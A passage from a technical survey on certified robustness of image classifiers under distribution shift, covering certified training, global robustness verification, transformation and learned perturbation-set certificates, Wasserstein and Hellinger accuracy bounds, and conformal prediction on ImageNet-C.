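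### Certified training without smoothing

Sun, Mehra and colleagues expected complete verifiers to find the same weakness, but tested only smoothing. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) provide related evidence from networks trained with interval bounds and similar methods. They tested these networks on corrupted MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, but measured accuracy, not certified radii, so Sun and colleagues' expectation remains untested.

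Certified training, like adversarial training, helped with noise, blur and pixelation but did worse than ordinary training on changes in brightness and contrast. Mao and colleagues explain that both methods mainly improve robustness close to the original images, while a change in brightness or contrast moves an image much farther. On MNIST, certified training did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges but worse on images with added stripes. Higher certified accuracy did not consistently come with higher accuracy on corrupted images.

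For corrupted images, Mao and colleagues report the share of its standard accuracy that a network keeps. This measure favors networks with low standard accuracy. One network with certified training for 8/255 was 54 percent accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 91 percent for a network with ordinary training. Even if a corruption did not affect the certified network at all, the ordinary network would be just as accurate on the corrupted images if it kept 60 percent of its standard accuracy.

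### Guarantees for every confident input

Global robustness avoids the need for a separate proof for each new input. Since only a constant classifier could keep its prediction unchanged around every input, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, require this only where the margin $m(x)$ is at least some threshold $t$:

$$m(x) \ge t \;\Rightarrow\; \hat y(x') = \hat y(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ that an allowed change can produce from } x.$$

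They look for the smallest such $t$ for each class. Once $t$ is known, checking a new input takes one run of the network and a comparison of the input's margin with $t$. The guarantee covers all possible inputs, so it holds under any distribution shift.

In the two-unit network from earlier sections, a change of up to 0.5 in each coordinate can lower the score difference $g$ by at most 1. Every input with $g$ above 1 therefore keeps its class A label under such changes, whether or not it resembles the training data. Any global Lipschitz constant gives a threshold in the same way, though the threshold is often higher than necessary.

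Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, puts two copies of the network into one mixed-integer problem, one for an unknown input and one for its altered version. The solver looks for the largest margin at which an allowed change can still produce a different label. An attack supplies a lower bound on this margin, and the solver runs for up to three hours to narrow the gap between the lower and upper bounds.

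The table gives the margin that VHAGaR proved sufficient for two small MNIST networks, as a percentage of the largest margin any input can reach. A dash means that no result was reported for that change. Each figure is an average over pairs of an original class and one wrong class, so ruling out every wrong class at once would require a larger margin.

| Allowed change | Ordinary training, 550 neurons | Adversarial training, 100 neurons |
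|---|---|---|
| Black 5-by-5 square in a corner | 9% | 2% |
| Brighter by up to 0.1 | 22% | 22% |
| Brighter by up to 0.25 | 31% | 38% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.05 | 44% | 58% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 0.1 | 59% | 81% |
| Rotation by 10° | 81% | – |
| Shift by 1 to 3 pixels in both directions | 93% | – |
| *Largest margin on any dataset image* | *30%* | *73%* |

A guarantee helps only if realistic images reach the threshold. For the ordinary network, even the most confident dataset images fall short of it on average in five of the seven rows. The adversarially trained network does better, since its most confident images reach the threshold for pixel changes of up to 0.05.

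The thresholds are high partly because the guarantee also covers meaningless inputs. Shifting a pattern of random dots by one pixel changes almost every pixel, and the network may be very confident about such a pattern. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen note that one could in theory restrict the guarantee to meaningful images, but that would require a formal description of them, which generally does not exist.

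Margin thresholds set by testing familiar images are too low for unfamiliar ones. For pixel changes of up to 0.1 on the ordinary network, a search through 70,000 dataset images found label changes only at margins of up to 18 percent, while VHAGaR found them at 49 percent.

Other definitions differ in which changes they forbid. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) also requires every neighbour of a confident input to have the same label. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) forbids only a change between confident predictions of different classes. In its example, the input is a single number, and the network is at least 75 percent confident of one class above 1.1 and of the other below −1.1. A change of 1.5 can move an input from 1.1 to −0.4, where the label differs but confidence is low. This violates the stricter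 definition but not the looser one, because inputs with confident predictions of different classes are at least 2.2 apart. The looser guarantee suits a system that rejects low-confidence predictions.

None of these definitions uses the true label, so a network can satisfy them and still be confidently wrong about foggy photographs. The definitions also cover only changes that someone has specified. VHAGaR's largest network had 2,077 neurons, far fewer than modern image classifiers.

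### A small radius as a warning

A system could still use small radii to decide which shifted inputs a person should check. Cullen and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may tend to have small radii because they lie near decision boundaries, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. They would allow it for ranking inputs by risk, though they think the only reliable signal for action is the absence of any certificate, as when a smoothed classifier abstains.

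The RAT experiments give the heuristic some support, since radii estimated with attacks detected errors on corrupted images better than other confidence scores did. The studies of certified radii under corruption cannot show whether wrong predictions had smaller certified radii than correct ones, because the average certified radius counts every wrong prediction as zero, whatever its actual certificate.

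A threshold chosen on ordinary images may also reject too many correctly classified images after a shift. With plain noise training, correctly classified images in fog have radii about a third smaller than those of correctly classified clear images, so the same threshold would reject more of them. Choosing a new threshold takes labelled examples from the shifted data, which one could use to measure accuracy directly.

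Large radii do not rule out errors either. In Gourdeau and colleagues' two-bit example, the shift halves one classifier's accuracy without changing any of its radii. A large radius on a shifted input is therefore not a reason to skip checking the prediction, even though a small one may be a reason to check it.

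## Certificates written for the shift itself

A ball of pixel changes is a poor description of fog or a tilted camera, but most proof methods also work for other sets of inputs. Some researchers therefore keep the proofs and replace the ball with a different perturbation set, which is the set of altered versions of an input that a guarantee covers. For an image $x$ with true label $y$ and perturbation set $S(x)$, they try to prove that

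$$x' \in S(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \hat y(x') = y.$$

Certified accuracy is then the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. If a shift replaces every image with a member of its perturbation set, certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy after the shift, for the same reason as when every input moves a short distance. The pixels may now change by any amount, but someone has to define the set, and the true label has to stay the same throughout it.

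### Rotation, brightness and other named transformations

Rotating an image changes thousands of pixels but has only one parameter, the angle. In the two-unit network $g = \mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2) - \mathrm{relu}(x_1-x_2) + 1$, rotating the input $(2,1)$ about the origin keeps the prediction at class A up to 39 degrees clockwise and 216 degrees anticlockwise. Half a turn anticlockwise moves the input an $\ell_2$ distance of 4.47, almost three times its robustness radius of 1.5. No rotation of the input reaches the nearest boundary point, $(2,-0.5)$, so that point does not affect the angle limits.

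In a rotated photograph, each pixel value is a complicated function of the angle. DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), encloses each of these functions between two straight lines. It fits the lines to a sample of angles, computes how far the function could cross them at other angles, and moves them outwards by that amount. A bound-propagation verifier then takes these lines as its input. The lines preserve the information that all pixels depend on the same angle, which a separate interval for each pixel would lose. Splitting the range of angles into smaller ranges makes the lines fit more tightly.

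*TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) adapts randomized smoothing instead. To certify against brightness changes, it adds one random offset to all the pixels of each copy before the vote. Two brightness changes in a row equal a single change by their sum, so the proof for ordinary smoothing still works with the offset in place of the image. The certificate covers every offset up to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the winning class's vote share. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a vote share of 99 percent, it covers brightening or darkening by up to 0.23, provided that no pixel value hits the limits of its range. The pixel balls that researchers can certify on ImageNet are far too small to cover such a change.

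Rotating a digital image twice does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the combined angle, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. TSS therefore certifies an ordinary $\ell_2$ radius at many sampled angles and computes how far the image can move between one sampled angle and the next. If the certified balls cover these gaps, they cover every angle in the range, so small pixel radii can together certify a much larger change. On ImageNet, this gave a certified accuracy of 30.4 percent for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

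All these proofs assume that the real change follows the formula. Moving a camera brings new parts of the scene into view, which rotating a finished photograph cannot do. The MetaRoom problems in the 2026 verification competition are more realistic, because each view is computed from a dense three-dimensional scan of a room. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, 93 of them with proofs. However, the camera movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. The competition version also gives verifiers only the lowest and highest value of each pixel, so they cannot use the fact that all the pixels depend on one camera movement.

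### Perturbation sets learned from data

Nobody has a formula for how snow changes a photograph of a street sign. Wong and Kolter (2021), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, instead train a generator on pairs of images, each with an original and an altered version. The generator $G$ takes an image and a short list of numbers $z$, called a latent code, and produces an altered image. Varying the code might vary the amount of snow. The perturbation set contains everything that the generator produces from codes within a distance $\delta$ of a typical one:

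$$S(x) = \{\,G(x,\ \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) : \|z\| \le \delta\,\}.$$

Two more networks compute the typical code for image $x$, $\mu(x)$, and how much codes usually vary around it, $\sigma(x)$. Since $\sigma(x)$ rescales the ball, the same $\delta$ can allow different amounts of change for different images and generators.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, connect the generator's output to the classifier's input and verify the two as one network. The combined network takes the code $z$ as input, so the task is again to prove that the prediction stays the same throughout a ball. This ball has only as many dimensions as the code, and distance in it measures how much the weather or lighting changes.

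The combined network is harder to verify than an ordinary classifier of the same size because most image generators end in a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function with no linear pieces for a verifier to enumerate. Wu and colleagues first enclose each sigmoid between loose linear bounds and try to prove the property. If this produces a counterexample, they run it through the real network. If it fails there, it was only a result of the loose bounds, so the program tightens them around that point and tries again. Wu and colleagues learned perturbation sets for changes in scale, brightness, contrast and blur on MNIST, and for brightness and fog on CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained with the shift in mind had much higher certified robustness to it than others.

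The number of certified images can fall quickly as the change grows. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), which includes the work with Wu, reports certificates against shear, a change that slants an image. Of 100 images, 76 had certificates at size 0.1 but only 4 did at size 0.2. Timeouts may account for some of the missing certificates.

Shear also appears in dist_shift, a group of competition problems that *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) already included. Each problem joins a generator of sheared digits to an MNIST classifier, and the tool must determine whether the classifier is correct on every generated version of one digit. In 2026, six of the eleven tools with reported results solved all 72 problems, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. SuperSimple, which does no splitting, found 53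 of the 64 proofs. Current verifiers can clearly handle these problems, but success on one kind of change to small digit images is weak evidence about snow or fog on photographs.

A generator can also work without an original photograph. In the competition's LinearizeNN problems, it produces an aircraft's camera view of a taxiway from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two latent variables for changes in the surroundings. A second network uses this view to steer the aircraft. Nine tools solved all 60 problems about whether the steering output stays close to a simpler linear model. These proofs cover every view the generator can produce for a range of positions, so they do not depend on a set of test images.

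### What the generator leaves out

A proof about generated images applies to real ones only as far as the generator reproduces them. Wong and Kolter prove that, if training succeeds well enough, a real altered image $\tilde x$ has, with high probability, a code of length at most $\alpha$ whose generated image lies within a distance $\beta$ of $\tilde x$. But $\tilde x$ itself may lie just outside the perturbation set, so extending the guarantee to it would also require certifying a pixel ball of radius $\beta$ around the generated images. The theorem also covers only the kind of shift in the training pairs, so a generator trained on light snow may not be able to produce images of a blizzard.

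Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the generator's quality, but point out that a failed proof provides a counterexample that a person can inspect. If the image looks like a plausible snowy sign, the classifier is wrong, and if it looks like nothing a camera would record, the generator needs more training in that region. Inspection can reveal unrealistic images in the set but not realistic images missing from it, because a successful proof leaves no counterexample to inspect. Only comparison with new real images could reveal those gaps.

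### Guarantees for every distribution within a given distance

A perturbation set limits the change to each image. A distribution-level certificate limits the average change, so a few images may change greatly if most change little. Let $c(x,x')$ be the cost of moving an input from $x$ to $x'$ while keeping its label, and let $W_c(P,Q)$ be the least average cost of turning distribution $P$ into $Q$. With distance as the cost, this is the Wasserstein distance. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, start from a dual formula for the highest expected loss over all distributions within cost $d$:

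$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(P,Q)\le d} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x)] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma d + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma(x)]\Big\}, \qquad \phi_\gamma(x) = \sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(x') - \gamma\, c(x,x')\big\}.$$

The number $\gamma$ penalizes movement, and $\phi_\gamma(x)$ is the highest loss reachable from $x$ after subtracting the penalty $\gamma\,c(x,x')$. The loss at $x'$ is therefore at most $\phi_\gamma(x) + \gamma\,c(x,x')$. Averaging this inequality over all the moves shows that the expression in braces is an upper bound for every $\gamma$, and by the duality theorem the best $\gamma$ makes it exact.

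The formula also improves the earlier bound based on Markov's inequality. Let the cost be $\ell_2$ distance, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. An input with certified radius $R$ has to move at least $R$ before the loss can become 1, so $\phi_\gamma$ is at most $\max(0, 1-\gamma R)$. Setting $\gamma = 1/r$ gives

$$\text{accuracy on } Q \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d}{r} - \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{R}{r}\Big)\Big],$$

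where misclassified inputs have $R = 0$. The Markov bound counts every input with a radius below $r$ as a full error, while this one gives partial credit. At $r = 72/255$, for example, an image with a radius of 36/255 counts as half an error. The table applies both bounds to the largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10, for an average move of $d = 0.05$.

| $r$ | Loss from movement, $d/r$ | Loss from small radii | Guaranteed accuracy | Markov bound |
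|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 35.4 points | 18.3 points | 46.3% | 46.3% |
| 72/255 | 17.7 points | 24.9 points | 57.4% | 50.9% |
| 108/255 | 11.8 points | 31.3 points | 56.9% | 44.0% |

The best guarantee rises by 6.5 points without any new measurements. Publishing each image's radius, not just certified accuracy at three distances, could raise it further.

Sinha and colleagues take squared distance as the cost and compute $\phi_\gamma$ by gradient ascent instead of using certified radii. This is reliable if the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, because the expression inside the supremum then has a single peak. A large $\gamma$ corresponds to a small shift, so the method suits small shifts. Ordinary ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness condition, since their slopes jump where a unit switches on or off.

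### Sensitivity multiplied by the size of the shift

If the loss has a Lipschitz constant $L$ and the cost is distance, setting $\gamma = L$ makes the dual formula very simple. Moving an input can never raise its loss by more than the price of the move, so $\phi_\gamma$ equals the original loss. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, build their guarantee on the resulting inequality:

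$$\text{expected loss on } Q \;\le\; \text{expected loss on } P + L\,d.$$

A verifier can supply an upper bound on $L$, which connects proofs about the network to performance after a shift. But the theorem as stated is false. It assumes only that the rule linking inputs to labels is the same before and after the shift, while the argument requires each moved input to keep its label.

Suppose an input is a single number whose true label is "cat" below 0.5 and "dog" above it. All the original inputs equal 0.49 and all the new ones equal 0.51. A network that always answers "cat" has $L = 0$, so the inequality implies that its expected loss cannot rise, but its error rate goes from 0 to 100 percent. The worked example by Gokavarapu and colleagues avoids this problem because the moved inputs keep their old labels.

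### Certificates that need less knowledge of the network

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, avoid smoothness conditions by adding random noise to a transformation's parameter. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, changing the parameter by $t$ changes the probability of a correct prediction by at most $2\Phi(t/2\sigma) - 1$. This function flattens as $t$ grows, so for a given average change $d$, the bound on the average loss of accuracy is largest when every input changes by the same amount:

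$$\text{accuracy on } Q \;\ge\; \text{accuracy on } P - \big(2\Phi(d/2\sigma) - 1\big).$$

Accuracy here means the average probability of a correct prediction under the noise. If the brightness noise has $\sigma = 0.2$ and brightness changes by 0.05 on average, accuracy falls by at most 10 points. This bound holds only if the shift consists of the chosen transformation.

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave the first useful guarantee of this kind on ImageNet. Its method requires only the network's outputs. It measures the shift by the Hellinger distance, which compares how probable each input is under the two distributions. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. Suppose half the test photographs are taken by day and half at night, but 64 percent of the photographs in use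 are taken by day. If nothing else changes, the distance is about 0.1. Apart from sampling error, a network that is wrong on 10 percent of test images can be wrong on at most 20 percent after any shift of that size.

The Hellinger distance suits changes in how often familiar inputs occur. It gives no useful guarantee if the new images could not have occurred before, because the distance is then 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100 percent. The Wasserstein distance is more useful in that case, because it can be small even for entirely new images, as long as each lies close to an old one.

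### How a guarantee loosens on ImageNet-C

Experiments with conformal prediction show what happens when a shift exceeds the limit assumed in a guarantee. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single label. It gives each labelled calibration image a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the true label, and finds a threshold that about 90 percent of the scores do not exceed. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score would not exceed the threshold. If the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, about 90 percent of these sets contain the true label. This share is called coverage.

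Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, calibrated a network on 1,000 clean ImageNet photographs and tested it on noisy, blurred and foggy ones from the ImageNet-C benchmark. Under Gaussian noise, the standard method's coverage fell from 87 percent at the mildest severity to 50 percent at the strongest.

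They then tested methods that raise the threshold to allow for a limited shift, in which every score may change by up to 0.002 and 2 percent of scores may change by any amount. Their strictest standard requires 90 percent coverage for at least 90 percent of possible calibration samples. The best usable method met this standard for all three corruptions only at the two mildest of the five severities.

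Protection against shift also makes the prediction sets less informative. On the mildest motion blur, this method raised coverage from 87.4 to 96.0 percent, but the typical set grew from 1.8 to 6.8 labels. Another method reached 96.7 percent, partly because its sets contained all 1,000 labels in 34 percent of trials. Allowing for larger shifts would make the sets larger still.

### Who specifies the shift

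None of these methods can determine from the original test set alone which shift will occur. Long and colleagues chose their limits so that one of the methods reached 90 percent coverage at the mildest severity, which required access to corrupted images. They call it an open problem to estimate the limit from data and account for errors in that estimate.

Some limits are easier to find than others. An engineer may know how far a camera can tilt on its mount, and that angle defines a set of rotations. A learned perturbation set requires observed or simulated examples of the shift. A limit on the Wasserstein distance is harder to justify. Estimating it requires samples from the new distribution, and in high dimensions such estimates can be far too large, as with the random points on a sphere. Unlabelled samples also cannot show whether the labels have changed. Without an estimate, the user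 has to choose a limit, and the guarantee holds only if the real shift is within it.

Intuition about which shifts are large can also be wrong. Long and colleagues tested a method that predicts where a vehicle will be in six seconds by assuming constant speed and direction. Its 90th-percentile error was nearly the same in Boston and Singapore, at 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. When the test shifted from vehicles driving straight to turning vehicles, that error rose from 20.2 to 29.7 metres and coverage fell to 67 percent. The important difference was in how the vehicles moved, which comparing street photographs from the two cities would not have revealed.

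*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs of this general kind for whole AI systems. They would require a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. An error in the world model would undermine the proof, just as a poor generator undermines a proof about snow.

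Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, while people can describe the physical world only approximately. He argues that proofs can't give strong guarantees against the most serious threats, because the systems involved are too complex to model and the initial conditions are too hard to measure. This objection is weaker for a tilted camera, where engineers can measure the angle and check the formula against real photographs, than for a classifier moved to a new hospital, where no such formula exists.
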